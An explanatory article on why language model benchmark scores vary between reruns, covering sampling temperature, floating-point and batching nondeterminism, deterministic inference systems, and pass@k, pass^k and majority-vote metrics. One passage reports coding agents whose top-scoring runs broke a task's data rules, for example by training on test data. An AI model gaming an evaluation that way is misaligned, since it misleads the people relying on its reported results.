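# How much language model benchmark scores change when the same test is rerun

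## What changes when the same model takes the same test again

A language model usually gets a different score when it takes the same benchmark a second time. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers, and the score is usually the percentage the model answers correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to decide whether a new training method works. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, the score may change by a tenth of a percentage point between runs. On one with thirty questions, it can change by more than ten points, which is more than many of the improvements that research papers report.

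A *run* is one pass of a model over every question in a benchmark, with one attempt per question. Two runs are comparable only if the tester holds fixed everything they can control: the model, the questions, the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of an answer and the settings for generating text. Changing any of these can change the score considerably, but it also makes the run a different test. This section covers the variation that remains when nobody has deliberately changed anything.

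### How chance enters an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher number means a more likely continuation. The software then converts these numbers into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the number for token *i*, its probability is

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

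where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Suppose only two tokens are in contention, with the numbers 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes them 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 makes them 62% and 38%. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's share approaches 100%. The formula itself breaks down at exactly zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction always to take the most probable token, a procedure known as greedy decoding.

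At any higher temperature, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. A number called the seed fixes the sequence of random draws, so researchers who want several independent runs change only the seed. Many also use a second setting, top_p, which removes unlikely tokens from the draw.

One randomly drawn token rarely matters by itself, but a reasoning model may write thousands of them before it states an answer. A different token early on can lead it to a different method, where it can make different mistakes. On an easy question, nearly all of these lines of reasoning end in the right answer, but on a harder one only some do, so the model's result depends on which one it happened to follow.

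Testers could remove most of this variation by using greedy decoding, but they often have a reason not to. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine small open models on mathematics problems. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores. Because temperature affects both how well a model performs and how much its score varies, they recommend choosing the best setting for each model and accepting the variation.

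### Models on which the user cannot set the temperature

Some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, found this with OpenAI's GPT-5 and repeated one of their experiments three times to see how much it mattered. In each run, they asked the model for 258 test cases for software specifications, and about 96% were valid each time. But for 10 of the 43 requirements, the number of valid test cases changed between runs.

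The restriction has since spread. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top_p from a request unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so users cannot control the temperature on those two models. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but a tester who uses it is testing the model without reasoning. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top_p and a related setting, top_k, on Claude Fable 5.2, where some values produce an error. For the preceding version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 1.0 as the only temperature a request may specify, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

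Google's position is harder to establish because the evidence comes from its developer forum. In *Cant change temperature using Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in AI Studio*, Manuel_Cojulun asked why the temperature control had stopped working and was told that this was intended and that Google recommends the default for Gemini 3 models. The API still accepted other values at that point. In a later post, *About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, another developer objected that the sampling parameters had been removed from the API too. Testers cannot reduce sampling noise on models with such limits, so they have to measure it.

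### Two further sources of variation

Sampling is the largest source of variation in most tests, but a server can produce different answers even without it. Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The order a graphics processor uses can depend on the hardware and on what other requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these small differences can change which one the model picks. This is one reason temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers.

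Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computing clusters to see how hardware affects scores. On AIME'24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, one model's scores differed by up to 8 points between clusters and another's by up to 6, even though each score was an average over several random seeds. Some of this difference is probably still due to random sampling. An average of ten runs on 30 questions has a chance error of about 2 points, so the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4 or 5 points even on identical machines.

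The remaining source of variation affects agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps by calling tools, browsing the web or running programs. Their results also depend on an environment that can change between runs. A web page may change, a search may return different results, or a program that finished in time yesterday may exceed its time limit today because the machine is busy. Two runs can then diverge even if the model would always choose the same tokens given the same inputs.

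### An invented exam

Each benchmark question counts 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average. How much the score varies between runs therefore depends on how often each answer would switch between right and wrong. A question's success probability, *p*, is the share of attempts the model would get right if it tried the question many times.

Suppose a model taking a 30-question exam always solves 10 of the questions, never solves another 10, and solves each of the last 10 half the time. On average it gets 15 right, a score of 50%. Only the last 10 questions vary between runs, each like a coin toss, so a run can produce anywhere from 10 to 20 right answers. About nine runs in ten fall between 13 and 17, or 43% and 57%. Two runs give the same score only about 18% of the time.

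The standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a run's score from the average, follows from the success probabilities:

run-to-run standard deviation = √( mean of *p*(1 − *p*) / *N* )

where *N* is the number of questions. The formula assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is zero for a question that the model always or never solves, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half. In the exam its mean is 10 × 0.25 / 30, or 0.083. Dividing by 30 and taking the square root gives 0.053, so the standard deviation is 5.3 points.

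The usual binomial formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *N* ), uses only the overall score *s* and gives a larger answer. For a score of 50% on 30 questions, it gives 9.1 points. This formula estimates how much the score would vary if every run used 30 new questions of the same kind, rather than the same 30. A new set might contain 13 questions that the model always solves and only 7 that it never does, which would raise the score without any change in the model or its luck.

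*Question noise*, which some papers call data noise, is the uncertainty that comes from having tested these questions and not others. *Run-to-run noise*, or prediction noise, is the variation between runs on the same questions. The binomial figure combines the two. The 5.3 figure is the right one for judging whether a model's score on this exam rose by luck. Both kinds of noise matter when estimating how good the model is at this kind of problem in general, and rerunning the test doesn't reduce question noise.

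More questions reduce both. With 500 questions in the same proportions, the run-to-run standard deviation falls from 5.3 points to 1.3.

### How large the variation is in practice

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of their nine models with 20 seeds, at a temperature of 0.8 and on fixed hardware and software. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and by up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40. They describe variation of this size as a standard deviation, but a standard deviation of 15 points is impossible on 30 questions. Even if every question were a coin toss, it would be 9.1. The figure makes more sense as a spread between runs, and a spread of that size is unremarkable, since 20 runs of the invented exam would span about 19 points on average from lowest to highest.

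The consequences for research were still serious. Several groups had reported gains from further training of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, but most of those gains fell within the range over which the original model's scores varied by chance. One of the retrained models, Open-RS1, averaged 28.9% over ten runs, compared with 28.7% for the original.

The repeat runs in *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, differed much less. The Jais Team ran each model three times on each benchmark and changed only the seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. On large benchmarks such as ArabicMMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less. A few benchmarks, most of them small, varied noticeably more. The most variable was AA-LCR-Ar, a 100-question test of reading long documents, where the standard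 deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. AraDiCE-Culture, which has 180 questions, was second with an average of 1.3.

The table sets some of these measurements beside the binomial figure for the same score.

| Model and benchmark | Questions | Runs | Score (%) | Run-to-run standard deviation (points) | Binomial formula (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented exam | 30 | calculated | 50.0 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
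| R1-Distill 1.5B, AIME'24 | 30 | 10 | 28.7 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| R1-Distill 7B, AIME'24 | 30 | 10 | 52.3 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Jais-3-7B, AA-LCR-Ar | 100 | 3 | 66.3 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, MATH500 | 500 | 3 | 84.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Jais-3-7B, ArabicMMLU | about 14,000 | 3 | 85.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

The number of questions explains most of the difference between the rows. The rest depends on how many questions a model passes on some runs and fails on others. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) had ten models attempt the same 28 tasks in particle-physics software five times. A fixed program graded the answers, so the grading added no noise. Only 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task had outcomes that varied between runs. The standard deviation of the number of tasks passed averaged 0.94 tasks, or 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 tasks if every outcome were a coin toss. One base model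 that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested solved no AIME'24 problem in any of ten runs, so its standard deviation was zero.

Three runs are enough to show that a score varies, but they give only a rough estimate of how much. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models three times each on 377 questions about engineering drawings. The standard deviations ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen3.8-Max to 3.0 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, although both models averaged about 47%. Perhaps there were many more questions that Luna could get either right or wrong from one run to the next. Luck could also account for much of the tenfold difference, since each model had only three runs.

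If runs differ only through independent sampling, the true run-to-run standard deviation on a test of *N* questions cannot exceed 50/√*N* points, which it reaches when the model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. For the 128 LED-BENCH questions about transportation drawings the limit is 4.4 points, yet Luna's standard deviation over three runs was 6.6. An estimate from only three runs can exceed the limit by that much through chance. But Li and colleagues also reached the models through outside providers, at default settings, and used three language models as judges, so a change in either the models or the judges could have added to the variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that one retrained model averaged 12% on the 500 questions of MATH500, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points over three runs. The limit there is 2.2 points, and independent sampling would almost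 never produce an estimate so far above it, so something else probably differed between those runs.

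## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answers, and how to make a run repeatable

Benchmark scores can change between runs even at temperature zero, though many testers run a benchmark only once at that setting, assuming a second run would repeat the first. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions, with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points.

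Their abstract also gives a gap of up to 70%, which is the difference between two composite scores. No two runs differed by that much. The "best possible" score counts a question as correct if the model got it right in at least one of the ten runs, and the "worst possible" score counts it as correct only if the model got it right in all ten. For the model Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, these composites were 75% and 3%, while the median run scored 31.5%. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly introduces the 70% figure as a gap between observed outcomes. In the invented exam, ten runs would almost certainly produce composites of 67% and 33%, because the model would get each of the ten uncertain questions right at least once and wrong at least once. The actual scores would span about 16 points.

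Atil and colleagues also measured how often all ten runs agreed. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time on 99.6% of the logical deduction questions, but used identical wording every time on only 36.8%. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer every time on 50% of the questions and used identical wording every time on none. Agreement was lower where responses were longer, and coding agents, which write a great deal, also vary at temperature zero.

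The researchers used all five models through APIs and could only guess why the results varied. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own graphics processors (GPUs), without the optimizations that make servers faster, they got the same results every time. This suggested that the variation came from how providers serve the models.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

When a computer rounds every result, the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it rounds to three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, then does the same after adding the second 0.004, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01. BF16, a 16-bit format common for running models, keeps the equivalent of two to three decimal digits, and FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps about seven.

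A model adds up long lists of such numbers for every token. A GPU does this on many cores at once, and the fastest way to divide the work depends on the size of the *batch*, the group of requests that the server processes together. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of four numbers. When the batch holds one request, the software splits the sum between two cores and then combines the halves, computing (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When the batch holds four requests, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums, and the order becomes *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can affect the arithmetic behind a tester's answer.

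Usually this makes no difference to the text, because one token is far ahead of the rest. At a temperature of 1, a small change *δ* in the number the model computes for a token changes the token's probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. A change of 0.05 moves a token at 50% by 1.25 percentage points, but a token at 99% by only 0.05. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found this pattern over 50 runs of several open models. Token probabilities varied considerably between about 0.1 and 0.9, and negligibly near 0 or 1. The variation was similar across models and GPUs, so they attribute differences in repeatability mainly to how many close choices a model faces and how long its answers are.

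*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two responses to the same question diverged at a close choice between words. In one response, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have".

One such change can alter the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again at six per second so that they shared batches. The two versions of a response typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference they differed again.

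### Why processor timing is not the main cause

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He argued against the common explanation that answers vary because of GPU timing. GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, so if software adds their results as they arrive, the order of addition can change from run to run. But the calculations that produce a token normally include no step that works this way, and a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time. A server that received exactly the same batch would therefore return the same results, but users can't control what else is in the batch.

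To test this, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The company then replaced the parts of the software whose order of addition depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses were identical. This is only one prompt and one model, but it is good evidence against the timing explanation, because the cores still finished in no fixed order.

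Yuan and colleagues repeat the timing explanation, but their measurements don't depend on it because they changed the batch size and hardware directly.

### Fixing the order of addition

A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a processor. It is *batch-invariant* if it gives a request exactly the same result whatever other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab had to change the kernels for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers.

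Normalization rescales the numbers that represent a token according to their average size. An ordinary kernel computes the sum for each token's average on one core, but in a small batch it may split that sum across several cores to keep them all busy. The batch-invariant version never splits the sum, even if that leaves some cores idle.

For matrix multiplication, ordinary software divides up the matrices in different ways depending on their size. The batch-invariant version always divides them the same way. In the company's test, it ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

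Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, is harder to make batch-invariant because the sum over a long text is too slow for one core. Ordinary software divides the sum into however many equal pieces will keep the cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece, so with a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always become three full pieces and one of 232. The software must also arrange stored and new tokens in the same way whether the server processes a prompt all at once or in parts.

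Even then, the choice of kernel can depend on the batch. *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that two kernels can each be batch-invariant and still round the same sum differently, so the software must not switch between them as the load changes. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, have deterministic modes that use a single conservative kernel for each operation.

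### Using more precise arithmetic

The other remedy is to make the rounding errors smaller. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding in several number formats. For each format, they ran all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows how much the score varied between combinations and on how many questions the text differed. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

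| Model and benchmark | Standard deviation, BF16 (points) | Standard deviation, FP32 (points) | Questions with differing text, BF16 | Questions with differing text, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME'24 | 4.60 | 0 | 100% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 100% | 7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 99.6% | 6% |
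| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench-Hard | 1.19 | 0.42 | 100% | 24% |

In the first row, temperature zero did not make the scores any steadier. Their standard deviation was 9.15 points, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 6.3 points for the same model on AIME'24 with random sampling. An estimate from 12 scores is rough, and 9.15 is slightly more than independent chance on each of 30 questions could produce, so the true figure may well be lower. Part of the variation came from changing the GPUs, which a single laboratory could avoid. But when only the batch size changed, the standard deviation ranged from 3.3 to 13.5 points, depending on the GPUs, though each of these figures comes from just three scores.

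Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, varied much less. It writes far shorter answers, and Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning models often assign nearly equal probabilities to the two most likely next tokens.

FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. To reduce this overhead, the researchers built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and the text differed on fewer than 3.4% of questions.

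### What each remedy leaves unfixed

FP32 reduces rounding differences from every source, including a change of GPU, but it doesn't guarantee identical output. As the table shows, the text still differed on about a quarter of the hardest programming problems. Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results when the batch changes, but not when the hardware or software changes.

Using a different number of GPUs is one such change. Several GPUs often share one model's calculations. Each adds up its own part of a sum before the software combines the parts, so moving from two GPUs to four regroups the sum. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same AIME'24 prompts produced different outputs on one, two, four and eight GPUs, and that the accuracy of Qwen3-8B varied by more than 4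 points. The paper's solution is to add numbers in pairs, following a tree that stays the same however many GPUs share the work.

A different type of GPU may use different built-in instructions for multiplying matrices, and a new software version may include different kernels. Zhao and colleagues exclude both changes from the guarantee for their own system. So that others can repeat a run, testers should report the GPU type and count, the serving software and its version, the number format, the seed, and the sampling settings.

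Anyone who needs a repeatable run should also keep unrelated requests off the server. Xin and colleagues found that answers generated with a fixed seed in SGLang's deterministic mode still changed when another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top_p. The answers stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling.

People who test a model through a provider's API control almost none of this. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the provider may even put a new version of the model behind the same name. The practical alternative for these testers is to average over several runs.

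### The price of repeatability

Batch-invariant kernels were at first slower than the ordinary ones. In the 2025 demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short responses from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42.

In January 2026, Gond and colleagues objected that this approach slows every request, including those that don't need repeatable answers. When one request in a batch of eleven needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to switch the whole batch to slower kernels. It produced about 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 in its normal mode. They also found that the batch-invariant matrix multiplication alone was 63% slower than the standard kernel.

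Their own system, LLM-42, generates text normally, then checks it by recalculating a group of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, which always gives the same result. If a token differs, the system goes back to that point and continues from there. It checks only the requests that need repeatable answers. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second.

CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues presented in August 2026, keeps most of the ordinary kernels. It processes each prompt separately, then generates the responses in a batch of fixed size, filling any empty places with padding. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The padding wastes computation when only a few requests are running, but a benchmark can usually supply hundreds at once.

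By November 2026, Xin and colleagues had reduced the slowdown much further. Their system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects which one runs. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. Some of the worst figures for those modes come from overloaded servers, but at loads that each system could handle, they still took at least twice as long as Detent in the two cases the researchers report. Detent needs tuning for the expected traffic, and in one test, settings meant for another kind of traffic made it more than four times slower.

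Some developers now build repeatability into their own software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant kernels for training and running the models, and reports that they add minimal overhead.

### Why answers change more than scores

Xin and colleagues also measured the effect of load alone. They ran two models on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark at three levels of load, using greedy decoding and the same hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but the three scores were 93.71%, 93.93% and 94.01%, so the lowest and highest differed by only four problems. For Llama-3.1-70B, the final answer changed on 16 problems, and the scores also differed by at most four problems.

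The total moves less because the changes partly cancel out. Some answers go from wrong to right while others go from right to wrong, and a change from one wrong answer to another has no effect. Suppose all 33 answers switched between right and wrong from one run to the next, each equally likely to go either way. The typical net change would be √33, or about 6 problems, which is 0.4 points. If all 33 went the same way, the score would move by 2.5 points. On a test of 30 questions, far fewer changes can cancel out, and each question is worth 3.3 points.

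### A repeatable run is still one draw

Repeatability makes faults easier to find, because if a score changes after somebody edits the software, the tester knows that the edit caused it. Zhang and colleagues add that a model used to grade other models should give the same answer the same mark every time. Repeatability also matters in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own graded answers. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed when the software that generated the answers and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities. Training went smoothly when the probabilities matched exactly, and also when a statistical correction was used instead.

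But a repeatable score can still be a lucky one. Suppose the model in the invented exam uses greedy decoding on a fully repeatable server and gets 7 of its 10 uncertain questions right. It will score 57% every time, even though it would average 50% over many sampled attempts. Changing one word in the prompt could change which uncertain questions it gets right, and a score of 43% would be just as likely as 57%. The tester would know that the new wording had changed the score, but not whether it had made the model better or worse at the exam.

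Joshi and colleagues argue that identical output should not be the default goal, because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible responses and a single fixed response shows only one of them. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the wording changed. Greedy decoding hid some abilities and made methods that compare several lines of reasoning less accurate. Rare but dangerous responses appeared only when the researchers sampled repeatedly and varied the prompts. They would rather keep the frequency of each response the same across seeds, hardware and batches, though they accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

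Most of this is a reason to avoid greedy decoding and single runs, and a tester can avoid both and still keep the arithmetic repeatable. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers from each of three models at temperature 1 with fixed seeds, and reproduced every answer exactly in different batches. With a system like this, a tester can run a benchmark under many seeds to measure how much the score varies, and still reproduce any single answer they need to check.

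## Choosing which score to report: one attempt, any of several, or all of several

Two models can average the same score over many runs and still suit different jobs. The model in the invented exam always solves 10 questions, never solves another 10, and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 10, so it averages 50%. A steadier model that always solves the same 15 questions and never solves the other 15 also averages 50%. A user who asks each question once will do equally well with either, on average. A user who can try five times and keep any correct answer will do better with the original model, but one who needs the right answer every time will do better with the steadier one.

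*Pass@1* is the expected share of questions that a model solves in one attempt. It describes ordinary use, where somebody asks once and acts on the answer. *Pass@k* is the expected share that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. This score is relevant when a checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, can pick out the right attempt. *Pass^k* is the expected share that it solves in all *k* attempts. It matters for work such as processing refunds, where an agent handles the same request many times and every failure is costly.

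In five attempts, the original model has a 31 in 32 chance of solving a coin-toss question at least once, and a 1 in 32 chance of solving it every time. Its pass@5 is therefore (10 + 10 × 31/32) / 30, or 65.6%, and its pass^5 is (10 + 10 × 1/32) / 30, or 34.4%. The steadier model scores 50% on all three metrics.

Pass^k assumes that every attempt is at the same question. If five questions are instead each drawn at random from the whole exam, either model has about a 3% chance of getting all five right.

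Pass@k is also limited because testers use the benchmark's answer key to find the correct attempt, and a user usually has no answer key. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, tested a more realistic way to choose an attempt. They asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Choosing whichever of three attempts scored highest on a set of test flights reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. But 10 of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the test flights. A team has to reject such runs before choosing the best attempt.

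### Estimating the scores from repeated attempts

Suppose a tester makes *m* attempts at a question and *c* of them succeed. For any *k* up to *m*, the estimates for that question are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero when *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, credit pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models trained on code, and pass^k to Yao and colleagues, who created τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to users.

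Both formulas count groups of attempts. C(*m*, *k*) is the number of groups of *k* that can be drawn from the *m* attempts, and C(*m* − *c*, *k*) is the number of those groups that contain no success. Each group is a fair sample of *k* attempts, so the share of groups without a success equals, on average, the probability that *k* attempts all fail. When *k* is 1, both formulas reduce to *c*/*m*, so pass@1 is the mean score of the runs.

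Estimating the success probability *p* as *c*/*m* and then calculating 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gives too low a result on average. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and makes two attempts, with *k* = 2. The true chance of at least one success is 75%. This calculation gives 0% if both attempts fail, 75% if one succeeds and 100% if both do. These outcomes have probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the average is 62.5%. The errors don't cancel because overestimating *p* by 0.5 adds 25 points, while underestimating it by 0.5 removes 75. The proper formula gives 0%, 100% and 100% for the same outcomes, which averages 75%.

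The corresponding shortcut for pass^k, *p*^*k*, overestimates the score on average. With five attempts at each question of the exam, the shortcuts would on average give 63.0% instead of 65.6% for pass@5, and 37.0% instead of 34.4% for pass^5.

Applying the shortcut to the overall score is a much worse mistake. For the exam, it gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%, because it assumes the model has a 50% chance of solving every question, even though there are 10 it never solves.

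Pass^2 is also useful for measuring noise. It equals the mean of *p*², so the run-to-run standard deviation from the first section is √( (pass@1 − pass^2) / *N* ). In the exam, pass^2 is 41.7%, which gives the same 5.3 points.

### Why pass@k, pass@1 and majority votes are not interchangeable

Comparing one model's pass@k with another's pass@1 can reverse their ranking. For example, a weaker model might always solve 7 exam questions, solve 10 others half the time and never solve the remaining 13. Its pass@1 would be 40%, below the original model's 50%, but its pass@5 would be 55.6%. A chart comparing the weaker model's pass@5 with the original model's pass@1 would show the weaker model ahead.

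Majority voting uses several attempts differently, by having the model answer a question *k* times and submitting the most common answer. Wang and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name self-consistency. It needs no checker and produces one answer that a user can act on. The answers must be in a form that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so the method is harder to use for computer programs, where two correct solutions may look very different.

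The result of a vote depends on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly on each of five attempts. If every wrong answer is different, the right answer wins whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 81% of the time. If the wrong answers are all the same, the right answer needs three votes and wins only 50% of the time. Voting can also lower a score. When a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote of five is right only 16% of the time, although at least one of the five attempts is right 83% of the time. A majority score therefore belongs in its own column, with the number of votes beside it.

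### 60,000 attempts at software tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured all three metrics on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. In each task, an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project, and automated tests check the result. The researchers used three open models. Qwen3-32B is a general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further as a coding agent, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral.

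The researchers ran each model in two agent programs, which pass its commands to the computer and return the results. These were nano-agent, a minimal program the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train that model. They ran each combination ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 12 configurations and 60,000 attempts. The table gives each configuration's mean score (its pass@1) and the standard deviation between runs, in points.

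| Model and agent program | Recommended temperature | Score there (%) | Standard deviation | Score at zero (%) | Standard deviation at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 | 0.7 | 16.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 22.3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
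| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 63.8 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 1.7 |

The highest and lowest scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Someone who ran the test only once could have reported any score in that range, and papers often claim improvements of only 2 or 3 points for new methods.

Temperature zero did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs. In four of them the standard deviation was higher at zero, though ten runs are too few to show that greedy decoding makes scores less stable. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, drops many times larger than chance could explain. Using temperature zero to get repeatable results would have badly underrated this model, and its score would still have changed from run to run.

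DeepSWE-preview, run in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent's chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 less than 1%. The real figures are far closer together because, as in the invented exam, there were many tasks that the agent nearly always or nearly never solved. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

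These results also show that comparing models on different metrics can be misleading. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 had similar pass@1 scores, 34.4% and 34.9%. Comparing DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 with Devstral-2's pass@1 would make DeepSWE-preview look 18 points better.

Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero gained the most from retrying, with pass@5 24.9 points higher than pass@1. The paper's introduction describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between the best and worst cases, but the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 for DeepSWE-preview was 37.4 points.

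### How two runs of one task ended differently

The researchers also measured where two runs of the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at a temperature of 1.0 and at the 56th at zero. An attempt runs to many thousands of tokens, counting the output of the agent's commands, so even at temperature zero the runs separated near the start.

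In one task, the agent had to change Django, a library for building websites, so that code could loop directly over its Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages. Qwen3-32B attempted this twice in nano-agent at temperature zero, and its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". Differences in batching can cause runs to diverge like this.

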